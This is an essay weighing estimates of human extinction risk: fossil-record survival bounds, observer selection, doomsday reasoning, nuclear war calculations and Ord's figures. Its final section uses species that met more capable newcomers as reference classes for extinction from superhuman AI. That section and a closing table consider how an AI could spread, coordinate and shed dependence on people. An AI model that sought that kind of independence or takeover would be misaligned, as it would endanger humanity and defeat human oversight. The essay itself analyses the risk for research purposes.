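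The argument does not require a constant risk. If the risk varied, the same calculation limits its average over the whole period. But today's risk could then be above that average, as it would be if hominin species become more likely to go extinct as they get older.

The figure for the genus *Homo* is the most impressive but the least secure. It relies on the assumption that the earliest members of the genus faced about the same risk as we do, although they had smaller brains and lived only in part of the world. Several species of *Homo* also died out during those two million years. A genus can lose most of its species and still survive, so its survival shows less about the risk to any single species. The unbroken survival of our own line of descent does not remove this problem, since we picked that line because it led to us.

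### Comparing the bound with other evidence

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues checked their result against four other kinds of evidence. A yearly risk of 1 in 14,000 equals 69 E/MSY, almost 40 times the highest of the mammal rates above, so the strictest bound is easily consistent with those rates. A risk of 1 in 870,000 is less clearly consistent, because it equals 1.15 E/MSY, which is below Barnosky and colleagues' rate of 1.8. At 1.8, a lineage would have less than a 3% chance of lasting two million years. Either our lineage has been safer than that of a typical mammal, or it has been lucky, or pseudoextinctions inflate the 1.8 figure.

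The lifespans of extinct hominin species are also consistent with the bound. *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000. The median for hominin species is about 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record. If the risk of extinction was constant, those medians correspond to about 1.1 and 0.7 E/MSY, even though our own lineage probably helped cause some of these extinctions.

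Most natural catastrophes are too rare to exceed the upper bound on the natural extinction rate. Asteroids at least a kilometre across hit the Earth about every 500,000 years, and those at least five kilometres across about every six million. Supernovae and gamma-ray bursts close enough to harm the Earth occur 100 million years or more apart. Flood basalts, vast outpourings of lava that scientists have linked to mass extinctions, occur every 20 to 30 million years. The five large mass extinctions occurred less than once every 100 million years on average, and counting 13 lesser episodes as well raises the rate to about once every 30 million.

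One estimate is that supervolcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of material happen every 17,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that this rate exceeds their bound of 1 in 14,000 per year, but 1 in 17,000 is slightly lower. The rate is well above their other bounds, so it would conflict with them if each eruption were likely to end the species.

The evidence suggests that volcanic supereruptions are not likely to cause human extinction. Judging by how often they occur, humans have lived through about a dozen. The largest eruption of the past two million years, at Toba in Sumatra, took place 74,000 years ago. Some researchers believe it nearly wiped us out, and *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) mentions a speculative estimate of 1,000 survivors. But sediments from Lake Malawi show no sign of a volcanic winter in East Africa, and people on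 the South African coast thrived before and after the eruption. Most of the great apes also show no collapse in numbers around that time. A severe but brief disaster could still be missing from these records, since some of them average the climate over decades.

### Why survivors may misjudge their luck

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also had to address the objection that any species able to study its own past must have survived it. The resulting bias is called an observer selection effect. For example, if observers can evolve only after ten million years without a large asteroid impact, they will all find such a period in their geological record, however often asteroids usually strike.

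*Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* illustrates the bias with a simple model in which a catastrophe happens with probability P and humans survive it with probability Q. Suppose there are 1,000 planets like ours, P is one half and Q is one tenth. Catastrophes strike 500 planets and leave survivors on 50 of them. Of the 550 planets that still have people, only 50, or 9%, have a catastrophe in their past, so their inhabitants will tend to put the probability at 9% when it was really 50%. The error is larger for deadlier catastrophes, and no observers would find a catastrophe in their past if it always killed everyone.

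Choosing evidence carefully can sometimes avoid the bias. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical change in empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If such collapses were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before the destruction arrived. The Earth formed relatively late, which suggests such collapses are rare.

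For human extinction, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modelled the bias directly. They assumed that early humans had to pass some further step before they could study their own survival, such as acquiring language, writing or science. They then asked how likely a 200,000-year record would be among populations that had both survived and taken that step. The answer depends on how the timing of the step works, and they tried four possibilities:

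- The step happens by chance, with the same probability every year.
- It happens by chance, but grows more likely with time, perhaps because the population grows.
- It consists of several smaller steps that must happen in order, each by chance.
- It takes a fixed number of years, with no element of chance.

If science has the same chance of arriving each year, selection has little effect. Even if science takes almost forever to arrive on average, selection multiplies the likelihood of an extinction rate m by only 1 + mt. At the strictest bound, mt is 13.8, so a likelihood of one in a million rises to about 15 in a million. Raising the extinction rate slightly, from 1 in 14,000 to 1 in 12,000 per year, brings the likelihood back to one in a million. The weaker bound moves from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000 per year.

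The effect is so small because survivors have short histories when extinction rates are high. Suppose that science takes a million years to develop on average, while species like ours typically die out after 1,000. Nearly all of them would die out before developing science. The rare species that succeeded would have taken only about 1,000 years on average, so its scientists would find that their species was young. Ours is 200,000 years old, and on this model selection cannot explain why it has survived for so long, though it can explain why observers find that they have survived at all.

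The same reasoning applies if the chance of observers appearing grows with time, or if their appearance requires a few steps. With a moderately rising chance or two steps, and the same high extinction rate, a typical observer's species is still only about 2,000 years old. The bias becomes severe only if the chance rises very steeply or there are many steps. For observers to find a 200,000-year history at the strictest bound, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues needed about 16 steps in one model and a similarly extreme setting in the other. With these settings, observers had less than one chance in a trillion of appearing within the first 10,000 years in either model.

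If a species always takes exactly 190,000 years to develop science, every species that has science must have survived that long, so our survival through those years is no evidence about the risk. Only the last 10,000 years of our record would count, and the strictest bound would weaken from 1 in 14,000 per year to about 1 in 700. If the waiting time were the full 200,000 years, our record would give no bound at all.

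Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reject this model because hardly any biological or cultural process runs to an exact timetable. If the yearly extinction risk is 1 in 10,000 and observers always take 200,000 years to appear, the chance of surviving long enough is exp(−20), or about one in 500 million, though the paper gives one in 200 million. Anyone who defends the model has to accept that we are the product of an event that rare, so it would be odd for them to insist that an early arrival of science was even rarer.

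They also point to the archaeological record. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. If some groups could be more than 100,000 years ahead of others, the timing of these advances was not fixed.

This evidence is suggestive, but it concerns art and tools rather than science. Science came after farming, and farming began in several regions within a few thousand years of the end of the last ice age, which suggests that a warm, stable climate triggered it. A shared trigger would make the timing less random than the African evidence implies. But people were already living during another warm period about 125,000 years ago, and nothing obvious made an earlier start impossible. It is much easier to believe that early science was unlikely than that its chance was below one in a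 trillion, so the objection probably weakens the bound only modestly.

### Gott's estimate from elapsed time

In *Nature* in 1993, the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott used humanity's age to predict how long humans will last, whereas Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use it to rule out high extinction rates. Gott assumed that we are observing our species at a random moment in its existence. There is then a 95% chance that the present falls within the middle 95% of its total lifetime. If 2.5% of that lifetime has passed, the future will be 39 times as long as the past. If 97.5% has passed, the future will be one thirty-ninth as long. For a species 200,000 years old, this gives between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

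On the same assumption, the chance of ending within the next y years is y ÷ (t + y), where t is the age so far. For the next century, the chance is about 1 in 2,000. That is lower than the 1 in 870 per century implied by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' weaker bound for *Homo sapiens*, but well above most of the rates for mammals.

Gott's formula uses no biology, which is both its attraction and its weakness. The constant-risk model gives the same formula if we treat every possible value of m as equally plausible beforehand. The fossil record shows that they are not equally plausible, since a yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million would be ordinary for a widespread mammal and a risk of 1 in 100 would be extraordinary. The formula also ignores the invention of nuclear weapons, so its answers for 1900 and 2000 differ only because humans had survived another century by 2000.

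The same facts about human history also give a very different result if we assume that we are random people rather than people living at a random time. Roughly 100 billion humans have been born so far, and about 130 million more are born each year. If each of us is equally likely to be anywhere in the order of all human births, the formula gives a yearly chance of about 0.13% that births will stop. This is a simple version of the doomsday argument. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), which develops a more elaborate version, puts the present yearly risk of a global catastrophe above 0.2%. Both figures are several hundred times higher than the 1 in 200,000 (0.0005%) that Gott's reasoning about time gives.

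*How to Select Observers* (2020) rejects the idea that we can treat ourselves as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. It argues that the only selection effect is that the world must have lasted until now. This rules out shorter histories but gives no further evidence about how soon the end will come, so we have to estimate that from the dangers themselves. The argument seems right for natural risks, because we know more than our own age: we also have direct evidence about asteroids, volcanoes and the lifespans of other species.

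### Which risks the bound covers

The 2019 bound applies only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history, but it can still help assess a natural danger that modern life has made worse. If a naturally occurring disease now had more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending humanity each year, most of that risk would be human-made. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that modern conditions such as air travel would have to have multiplied the ancient risk by at least 14, using their strictest bound, or by 870, using the one for the genus *Homo*.

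The record for entirely new dangers is too short to exclude much. If we put 80 years of survival with nuclear weapons into the same formula, the one-in-ten threshold rules out only yearly extinction risks above about 3%.

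## Whether the species rate still applies to a species with technology

The record for new dangers is short, so some people use the much longer record of other species instead. They assume that humans face roughly the same extinction risk as a typical mammal species until someone shows otherwise.

### The base-rate argument

Vasco Grilo has defended this approach on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website about how to do the most good. In 2024 he bet against Greg Colbourn, who expected human-level AI within five years and thought it about 90% likely to bring doom. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports, as he explains in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to Grilo or an organization of his choice.

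Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. He told Colbourn that mammal species usually last about a million years, which suggests a yearly risk of one in a million, and that he knew of no detailed quantitative model that made a much higher risk convincing. He then divided this estimate by ten because he thought people had tight control over the development of AI.

Colbourn replied that the lifespan of mammal species was hardly relevant, since there had been no significant technology for 99.99% of the past million years, or all but about a century.

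Grilo's method is normal in forecasting, and his figure for mammals is within the range of published estimates. Colbourn objects that the coming century may not resemble the years in the record. An insurer would want to know if a warehouse owner had just started storing fireworks there, even if the warehouse had gone a hundred years without a fire.

A base rate can stop applying, as it has for some other mammals. Mammals died out at a rate of roughly one in a million before humans interfered, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that human activity is now dramatically raising extinction rates for many species. The background rate would be a poor estimate for a rhinoceros today, because people now hunt it with rifles, even though its body and habits have hardly changed. Fossils from before the rifle can't be used to estimate the danger from rifles, or the danger to us from nuclear weapons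 or engineered germs.

The bet is weaker evidence of the size of the disagreement than it seems. Grilo calculated that his €10,000 would have grown by about 20% if invested, so for the bet to be worthwhile, his expected payout had to be at least 60% of the €20,000. Anyone who trusted Colbourn to pay and put the chance of extinction by 2028 below about 40% could have made the same bet, so winning it would not show that one in ten million was a better estimate than one in ten.

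Grilo's own estimate did not follow from the base rate either. Earlier in 2024, also starting from one in a million, he had guessed that AI's yearly extinction risk between 2025 and 2050 was one in 100,000, a hundred times the figure he later gave Colbourn for all risks together. The difference came from his judgement about AI, and the fossil record provides no evidence about AI.

### How typical a mammal we are

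Humans differ from most mammals in ways that should lower the risk of extinction. According to an article in The Conversation, we have the largest geographic range of any mammal and eat thousands of kinds of plant and animal. If a disaster killed 99% of us, tens of millions would remain. We also adapt through culture, which changes much faster than genes do. Whales took millions of years to evolve flippers and sonar, while people invented boats and fish-finders within a few millennia.

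Other traits make us more vulnerable. Large, warm-blooded animals need a large, steady supply of food, so even a short interruption can kill them, whereas some turtles and snakes can go months without eating. We also have few children and take a long time to raise them, which slows recovery from a population crash.

A study of mammals at 64 forest sites in Africa, Asia and the Americas found that the species most at risk over the past 130,000 years had large bodies, small brains, a carnivorous diet and slow reproduction, Michigan State University reports. Humans have large bodies and reproduce slowly. But according to Wageningen University & Research's *New study shows timescale is crucial for assessing extinction risk*, which describes the same research, which species look most vulnerable depends on how far back one looks. A trait that protected a mammal in the past may not protect it from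 a new danger.

A wide geographic range protects humans very well against a drought or a volcano, because people elsewhere are unharmed, but much less well against a disease that travels by plane. Culture helps people survive disasters, but it also produced nuclear weapons. These traits are therefore good reasons to estimate our natural risk as lower than a typical mammal's, as Grilo does, but they don't justify a low estimate for human-made risks.

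Technology can make a natural event more dangerous. A small asteroid impact 50,000 years ago would have been a local disaster. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that a country today might mistake one for a nuclear attack and retaliate.

Treating humans as an ordinary species can give a worrying answer. Henry Gee, a palaeontologist and an editor at *Nature*, argued in *Scientific American* in 2021 that our species is already in decline. He pointed to falling birth rates and sperm counts, low genetic variation, and the damage people have done to their own habitat. He also cited extinction debt, the ecological term for the delay between a loss of habitat and the extinctions it causes. During that delay, a species can look abundant even though it is bound to disappear. Gee suspected that the human population would soon collapse, not just shrink.

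The signs Gee describes are weak evidence that humans will go extinct any time soon, though they would worry a biologist who saw them in another mammal. If women everywhere had 1.5 children on average, rather than the roughly 2.1 needed to keep a population stable, each generation would be about 71% as large as the one before. The population would take some 47 generations, or about 1,400 years, to fall from eight billion to a thousand. The decline would probably stop long before then, because groups that had more children would make up a growing share of the population. Low genetic variation has not prevented humans from multiplying to eight billion. Extinction debt is harder to dismiss because, as Wilson admitted, nobody knows how much damage to ecosystems people can survive.

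Many of the causes Gee lists are also products of technology, including contraception, pollution and intensive farming. If he is right, humans will dwindle slowly, as many other species have, but largely because of their own inventions.

### Two calculations of nuclear extinction

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 to illustrate how far human-made risks might exceed natural ones. During the crisis, President John F. Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction through nuclear winter, the risk of extinction that year was at least 1 in 3,000. That is more than four times the loosest upper bound on natural risk, 1 in 14,000.

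Grilo arrived at 5.93 in a trillion per year in his post *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*. He began with three probabilities:

1. The chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon in war in a given year is 1.31%, based on predictions from the forecasting site Metaculus.
2. If that happens, the chance that the world can no longer produce enough food for everyone is 4.22%.
3. If food runs short in this way, the chance of human extinction is one in a million.

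Multiplying these gives 5.53 in ten billion. Grilo also used the death tolls of past wars to estimate the yearly chance that a war causes extinction, and got 6.36 in 100 trillion. His final figure is the geometric mean of the two results (the square root of their product).

| Step | Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Grilo | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of nuclear war in the year | 1 in 3 | 1.31% | 25 |
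| Chance of extinction if it happens | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 24 million | 24,000 |
| Averaging with past wars | None | Divides the result by 93 | 93 |
| Yearly risk of extinction | 1 in 3,000 | 5.93 in a trillion | 56 million |

Kennedy and Grilo differ on the chance of war because Kennedy was describing a crisis and Grilo an average year. If the annual chance of war is Grilo's 1.31% and one war in 1,000 causes extinction, the risk of extinction would be about 1 in 76,000 per year. That is well below the loosest bound on natural risk but above the stricter bound of 1 in 870,000 for the genus *Homo*.

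Most of the gap comes from different estimates of the chance that a nuclear war would end the species, and neither side has much evidence for its figure. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues simply assume one in a thousand. Grilo takes his one in a million from the lifespan of mammal species. A commenter called Michael objected that this lifespan is an average over all conditions, whereas the calculation needs the risk during a famine. Michael pointed out that if the risk were one in a million both with and without a nuclear war, nuclear war would add no risk.

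Grilo answered that humans normally produce far more food than they need, so they are safer than a typical mammal and would become like one only in a famine. This removes the contradiction but does not justify his figure, because a typical mammal species in a typical year is not in a worldwide famine. The reindeer on St Matthew Island died out after losing most of their food, but a single herd that could not leave is a poor guide to humanity. Grilo also cites a guess by Luke Oman, a nuclear winter researcher, that an especially severe nuclear winter would carry an extinction risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. That is 10 to 100 times Grilo's figure, but it applies to a darker and colder winter than the one at which Grilo expects food to run short.

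The estimate from past wars is even less secure. It combines 111 statistical models of how many people die in wars. Stephen Clare used just one, the Pareto distribution, and got a yearly extinction risk of 0.01%, more than a billion times the combined estimate. Grilo and Clare also disagreed about the data. In *Can a war cause human extinction*, Grilo defends using each year's war deaths as a share of the world population, whereas researchers on international relations usually count the deaths in each war.

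No recorded war has killed more than a few per cent of humanity, so the models extrapolate far beyond the data, which is why their results can differ so much. Grilo argued that this need not make the result uncertain in any way that matters, just as we can be sure that nobody will grow ten metres tall even though the human body is complicated. A critic replied that we know this from billions of people, whereas predicting nuclear war from past wars is more like predicting an adult's height after seeing a few thousand monkeys and one human infant.

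Grilo's choice of a geometric mean also lowers his answer. If you choose blindly between two parachutes, one that fails once in ten jumps and one that fails once in ten million, your chance of failure is about 1 in 20, which is the ordinary average. The geometric mean is 1 in 10,000. Someone who gives two models of nuclear war equal credence is in the same position. The ordinary average of Grilo's two results is about 2.8 in ten billion, 47 times his final figure.

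Other estimates fall in between. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, put the yearly extinction risk from nuclear war at 3.57 in a million up to 2050. A commenter in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction* put the total risk from its direct effects well below 0.1% up to 2100. Grilo objected that the superforecasters could be right only if his model missed 99.9998% of the risk. His critic did not find that surprising. If a program for printing random digits prints 200 zeros in a row, it almost certainly has a bug, however unlikely a working program would be to print them.

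The superforecasters' figure is more believable than either calculation, because it allows for mistakes in the models without taking a crisis year as typical. If it is right, nuclear weapons have raised a human extinction rate of one in a million to about 4.6 in a million. The total could be higher if a nuclear war led to other disasters. One commenter on Grilo's post thought most of the danger came from such disasters, because a war might release secret stocks of biological weapons or destroy the cooperation people need to manage other threats.

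### How a small doubt changes the estimate

The parachute example also bears on the base-rate argument as a whole. Suppose you are 95% confident that the species rate of one in a million still applies, but think there is a 5% chance that technology has raised the yearly risk to one in 1,000. Your overall estimate should be:

0.95 × 0.000001 + 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000051

This is about 51 in a million, and 50 of the 51 come from the possibility you consider unlikely, so the result depends almost entirely on how much weight you give the higher rate.

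| Weight on a rate of 1 in 1,000 | Overall yearly risk | Share due to the higher rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in a million | 0% |
| 0.1% | 2 in a million | 50% |
| 1% | 11 in a million | 91% |
| 5% | 51 in a million | 98% |
| 20% | 201 in a million | Over 99% |

To keep your estimate of extinction risk within a factor of two of the species rate, you would have to be 99.9% sure that the higher rate is wrong. Even precise knowledge of how long mammal species last can't make you that sure, because the doubt is about whether those lifespans are still relevant to a species with technology.

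Our survival since 1945 does little to remove the doubt. Humans had about a 92% chance of lasting 80 years at a yearly risk of one in 1,000, and were almost certain to at one in a million. This small difference reduces the weight on the higher rate only from 5% to 4.6%, and the overall estimate of yearly risk from 51 to 47 in a million. If nothing else changed, humans would have to survive for about 4,000 years before the two rates contributed equally to the estimate.

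Eighty years is long enough to test much higher rates. At a yearly risk of one in ten, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 4,600. Someone who gave that rate a weight of 5% in 1945 should give it hardly any today, and it would now add only about one in a million to their estimate of the yearly risk. But surviving those eighty years can't rule out a high risk from a recent technology.

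Grilo accepts that a best guess should average over different possibilities, but denies that every model deserves a substantial weight. He thinks a model that predicts a high risk should get less weight because its prediction conflicts with the low rate in the historical record. He is right to be cautious, since otherwise anyone could invent a very high rate, give it a weight of 5% and produce a frightening average. But the historical record can't count heavily against a claim about new technology, since a high risk today is compatible with a low risk in the past. The weight has to depend on evidence about how the technology might kill everyone and what would stop it.

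### Ord's estimates

The philosopher Toby Ord, one of Snyder-Beattie's co-authors, estimated both kinds of risk in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. His figures are for existential catastrophe over the next hundred years.

| Risk | Ord's estimate |
|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
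| AI with goals that conflict with ours | 1 in 10 |
| All human-made risks | 1 in 6 |

Ord estimates the total natural risk at one in a million per year, the same rate Grilo starts from, so they agree about the ordinary risk to humans but disagree about how much technology adds to it. Ord's estimate of one in six for human-made risks over the next century equals about 0.18% per year, or 1,800 times his natural rate. Part of that figure covers disasters that some people would survive, but even if only a tenth of it were extinction, human-made extinction risk would still be about 180 times the natural risk.

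In a 2024 talk, Ord said that since he wrote the book, the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen.

The statistician Steven Stern (2023), in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?*, objects that nobody can check estimates like Ord's. If a weather forecaster often gives a one in six chance of rain, we can check whether it rains on about a sixth of those days, but human extinction can happen only once. Stern thinks Ord's figures are more useful as a ranking, although he would place AI much lower. Estimates can differ widely even where there are observations to work from. The scientist Jean-Marc Salotti used the record of impacts on the Moon to estimate the chance of an asteroid ending humanity this century at 1 in 300 million, 300 times lower than Ord's figure.

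Ord intended his estimates to give only the right order of magnitude. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, says it is reasonable to regard the estimates as partly guesswork. The review compares them with a 2008 survey in which experts on global catastrophes put the risk of extinction before 2100 at 19%, also mostly from new technology. The survey supports Ord's estimates only weakly, because its answers were also subjective and people who expect catastrophes are more likely to become experts on them.

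### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks estimates like Ord's are much too high. He has criticized the figures for climate change and engineered pandemics, and he once put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI at 0.00002%. That is half a million times lower than Ord's estimate for AI, although Thorstad's figure covers a narrower scenario and a shorter period.

Thorstad's criticism is strongest for dangers where other researchers have looked for a way everyone could die. Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war, pandemics and environmental damage could each be catastrophic, but that it is unclear how plausibly any of them could cause extinction. Grilo complains that people first point to a specific danger, such as famine after a nuclear war, and then, when closer study makes extinction from it look unlikely, turn to vaguer dangers that nobody can study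 as closely.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a century ago, extinction from nuclear weapons or climate change might have seemed extremely implausible, and that future technology could bring other risks that we don't foresee. This is a reason not to dismiss the vaguer dangers. It makes a very low estimate hard to defend, but it does not support any particular high estimate.

Thorstad also challenges the belief that reducing a risk is especially valuable when the risk is high. In his simplest model, humanity faces the same risk r in every century, and each century it survives is equally valuable. The expected number of centuries it survives is (1 − r) ÷ r. With Ord's estimate of one in six, that number is five, and removing all of this century's risk would raise it to six. With a risk of 1 in 10,000, doing so would raise the number from 9,999 to 10,000. The gain is one century in both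 cases, because people who survive a dangerous century face the same danger in the next.

The answer changes completely if the danger is temporary, as Sagan believed when he wrote of a time of perils.

| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Expected centuries | Gain from removing this century's risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 1 |
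| 1 in 6 | 1 in 10,000 | 8,333 | 1,667 |

People who think the risk is high now, and want to reduce it mainly for the sake of a very long future, therefore need to explain why it will later fall so far. Thorstad doubts the usual explanations. Humanity may become wiser, but he sees little sign that this will happen quickly enough. Settlements on other planets would protect people from an asteroid, but perhaps not from hostile AI, and they would take a long time to become self-sufficient.

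The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell offered another explanation in 2020: economic growth would eventually make societies rich enough to spend much more on safety. Thorstad replies that their model ties the danger to how much people consume, whereas the risks that worry Ord most come from new inventions. A richer society can also invent dangerous things faster.

Some defenders of the "time of perils" view argue that a high risk can't last. At one in six per century, humanity would have only about a 1 in 80 million chance of surviving a hundred centuries, so either the risk falls or we die out. This is true, but it gives no reason to expect the risk to fall. A better reply is that natural risk is very low, so people who brought the human-made dangers under control could be safe for a long time. They would have to keep controlling new dangers as well as the present ones,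 or human-made risks would keep the background rate of extinction above the natural one.

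## What extinction base rates say about AI

Nobody has a record of species that built advanced AI and then survived or died out, so anyone estimating a base rate for extinction from AI has to use other kinds of events, and the estimate depends mostly on which kind they choose.

### Freitas-Groff's reference classes

Zachary Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected groups of past events that might resemble the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that surpasses people across mental tasks in general. For each group he looked for how often extinction or something like it followed. He also estimated how large a share of the available resources the new arrival took. The extinction figures for the first 50 years after such an AI appears are:

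| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more capable species | 0% | 67% | 6.7% |
| Inventions that might once have seemed fatal | 0.6% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Serious defects in consumer products | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.3% |
| Accidents with AI systems so far | 0% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| Other supposed threats to human survival, such as asteroids and biological attacks | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% |

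Some of these classes are much better guides to extinction risk from AI than others. The highest figure for product defects is the share of car models that manufacturers recall within 50 years, and a recall is far less severe than an extinction. For AI accidents, Freitas-Groff fitted curves to the number of people killed in past incidents and extended them to eight billion deaths, but none of the curves passed a test of fit. He gave most weight to the arrival of a more capable species, followed by the other threats to human survival.

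Freitas-Groff's estimates of the chance of human extinction from AGI by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, a factor of about 1,700. How he combines the reference classes matters almost as much as the classes themselves. An ordinary weighted average gives about 4%, while a geometric mean gives about 0.03%. He concludes that history gives good reason to take the risk seriously, but that most classes don't support a chance of extinction above one half. He offers the figures as a starting point for people to adjust.

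### Three classes side by side

Estimates of the risk of human extinction over the same 50 years differ greatly depending on whether they are based on the background extinction rate of mammals, the record of feared inventions, or the fate of species that met a more capable newcomer.

| Reference class | Evidence used | Risk over 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals in ordinary times | One in a million per year | 0.005% |
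| Feared inventions, counted one by one | No extinctions | 0.6% |
| Feared inventions, grouped into distinct kinds | No extinctions | 5% |
| Large animals after humans arrived | Half of the species lost | 50% |
| The same losses, shared among eight species of great ape | Half divided by 8 | 6.25% |
| The same losses, shared among 450 species of primate | Half divided by 450 | 0.11% |

The mammal figure is open to the objection that Colbourn put to Grilo, since it leaves out any danger that AI adds.

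To estimate the extinction risk from inventions, Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. His prior, the assumption he made before looking at the record, was that the chance of such an invention killing everyone averages 50%. After n inventions and no extinctions, the estimate falls to 1 ÷ (2n + 2). His figures are 1 in 20, counting nine distinct kinds of invention, and 1 in 164, counting 81 separate inventions.

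With so few cases, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. An equally loose prior averaging 1% would give 0.1% after nine harmless inventions, a fiftieth of Freitas-Groff's figure. The count of extinctions would also be zero whatever the risk, because no one would be left to record one. Freitas-Groff thinks his estimate is probably too high, since it leaves out everything else we know about human survival.

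The figure for newcomers depends on how fast they act. The animals disappeared over some 36,000 years, and if the losses had been spread evenly, the chance that a given species died out in any 50 years would have been about 0.1%. Getting to 50% requires assuming that AI would do in decades what took humans millennia. Freitas-Groff measured time partly in calendar years and partly by the number of computations that human brains had performed, which AI might match much sooner. He included calendar years because even an AI that thinks very fast may need time to change the physical world.

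He divided the losses among apes or primates because, as far as he knows, the other species caused no extinctions despite being intelligent. This treats humans as one draw from a group of intelligent animals, which makes sense if we know only that AI will be more intelligent than what came before. But someone who expects AI to surpass us by as much as we surpass other animals should compare it with humans rather than with the average primate, and so has no reason to divide the losses.

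Freitas-Groff cites a point by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that favours dividing. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but the survival of mice never depended on chimpanzees. Greater intelligence alone doesn't give one species power over another's future, so we need to know what else the destructive newcomers had.

### Why most newcomers do not finish off their victims

In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt used records of disasters that killed a large share of humanity and of extinctions of other species.

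Since 1500, eleven events have each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, which implies about a 2% chance of such an event per year. All were wars, famines or epidemics. Events that killed at least 10% were about a tenth as frequent, and Steinhardt found that frequency is roughly inversely proportional to the share killed. Extending that pattern to 100% would give a yearly extinction risk of 1 in 5,000. But even the loosest upper bound on that risk, based on how long humans have survived, is 1 in 14,000, so the pattern must stop holding before it reaches extinction.

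Extinctions of other species provide more direct evidence. Steinhardt says that about 34% of all mammal species died out in the late Quaternary extinctions, between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, compared with the 4% or so he would have expected at the background rate. Freitas-Groff gives the same 34% figure for large and medium-sized mammals, which fits better with the evidence that the largest animals suffered most.

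Researchers long disputed whether humans or a changing climate caused the extinctions. Steinhardt follows a 2006 review by Paul Koch and Anthony Barnosky, who concluded that both contributed. Humans caused nearly all the losses in Australia and on most islands and most of those in North America, while climate was the main cause in Eurasia. Humans probably contributed most through hunting. They also burned habitats and brought dogs, pigs and rats that preyed on local animals.

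Most predators never drive their prey extinct. When prey become scarce, predators starve and the prey recover. Prey also evolve better defences as predators improve. According to Steinhardt, a predator usually causes an extinction only if it enters a place where the prey have not adapted to it, and if it has other food to live on while the prey disappear. Humans met both conditions. They could keep hunting the last mammoths because they didn't need mammoths to survive.

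The same mechanism protects most hosts from disease, because a germ that kills too many hosts runs out of bodies to infect. The dangerous exceptions are germs that can survive for a long time outside a host or live in a second species without killing it.

The sudden arrival of humans seems to have made extinctions more common. Freitas-Groff reports that 62 to 80% of large animals died out in the Americas and Australia, where modern humans were new to them, but only 11 to 26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had lived beside humans or their ancestors for far longer. He compares this with the worry that AI might improve too quickly for people to adjust. Differences in climate could explain part of the gap, but it is consistent with the idea that time to adapt matters.

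### Neanderthals and other close relatives

Neanderthals and the other human species that met ours may be a closer comparison than mammoths, because they ate similar food to our ancestors, used tools and competed with them for the same places. We might be in a similar position to those species if AI systems come to do the same work as people and need the same land and energy.

At least four kinds of human besides *Homo sapiens* were alive within the past 100,000 years or so: the Neanderthals, the Denisovans, and the small-bodied *Homo floresiensis* and *Homo luzonensis* of island Southeast Asia. All of them have disappeared, which, taken at face value, is a loss of 100%.

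But researchers dispute how many of these extinctions our species caused. Many attribute most hominin extinctions to climate change, and the evidence that *Homo sapiens* wiped out *Homo floresiensis* is weak. The evidence is stronger for Neanderthals, who disappeared from Europe within several thousand years of our arrival, although climate and their small numbers may have contributed. Our species also partly absorbed Neanderthals by interbreeding with them, and many people alive today carry some of their DNA.

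If our species caused one extinction among the roughly 18 species of *Homo*, the rate is about 6%. But most of the 18 died out before our species existed. Among the four that overlapped with us, one extinction is a rate of 25%. We don't know why any of the four died out, so the true rate could be anywhere from zero, if climate caused every extinction, to 100%, if we caused them all. Four extinctions with unknown causes can't support a numerical estimate, though they do count against the idea that intelligence and tools make a species safe from a more capable rival.

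### What carries over to AI

| Feature of newcomers that ended other species | Does AI share it? |
|---|---|
| They could multiply and spread widely | Yes. People or programs can copy AI software quickly |
| Their victims had little time to adapt | Partly. AI improves much faster than humans evolve, but people can also adapt through laws and engineering |
| They acted in coordinated groups | Increasingly. Developers can train AI systems to work together |
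| They did not depend on their victims | Not at present. People supply the electricity, the chips and the repairs |
| They arose independently of their victims | No. People build, train and deploy AI |
| Their victims could not foresee the danger | No. People are already arguing about it |

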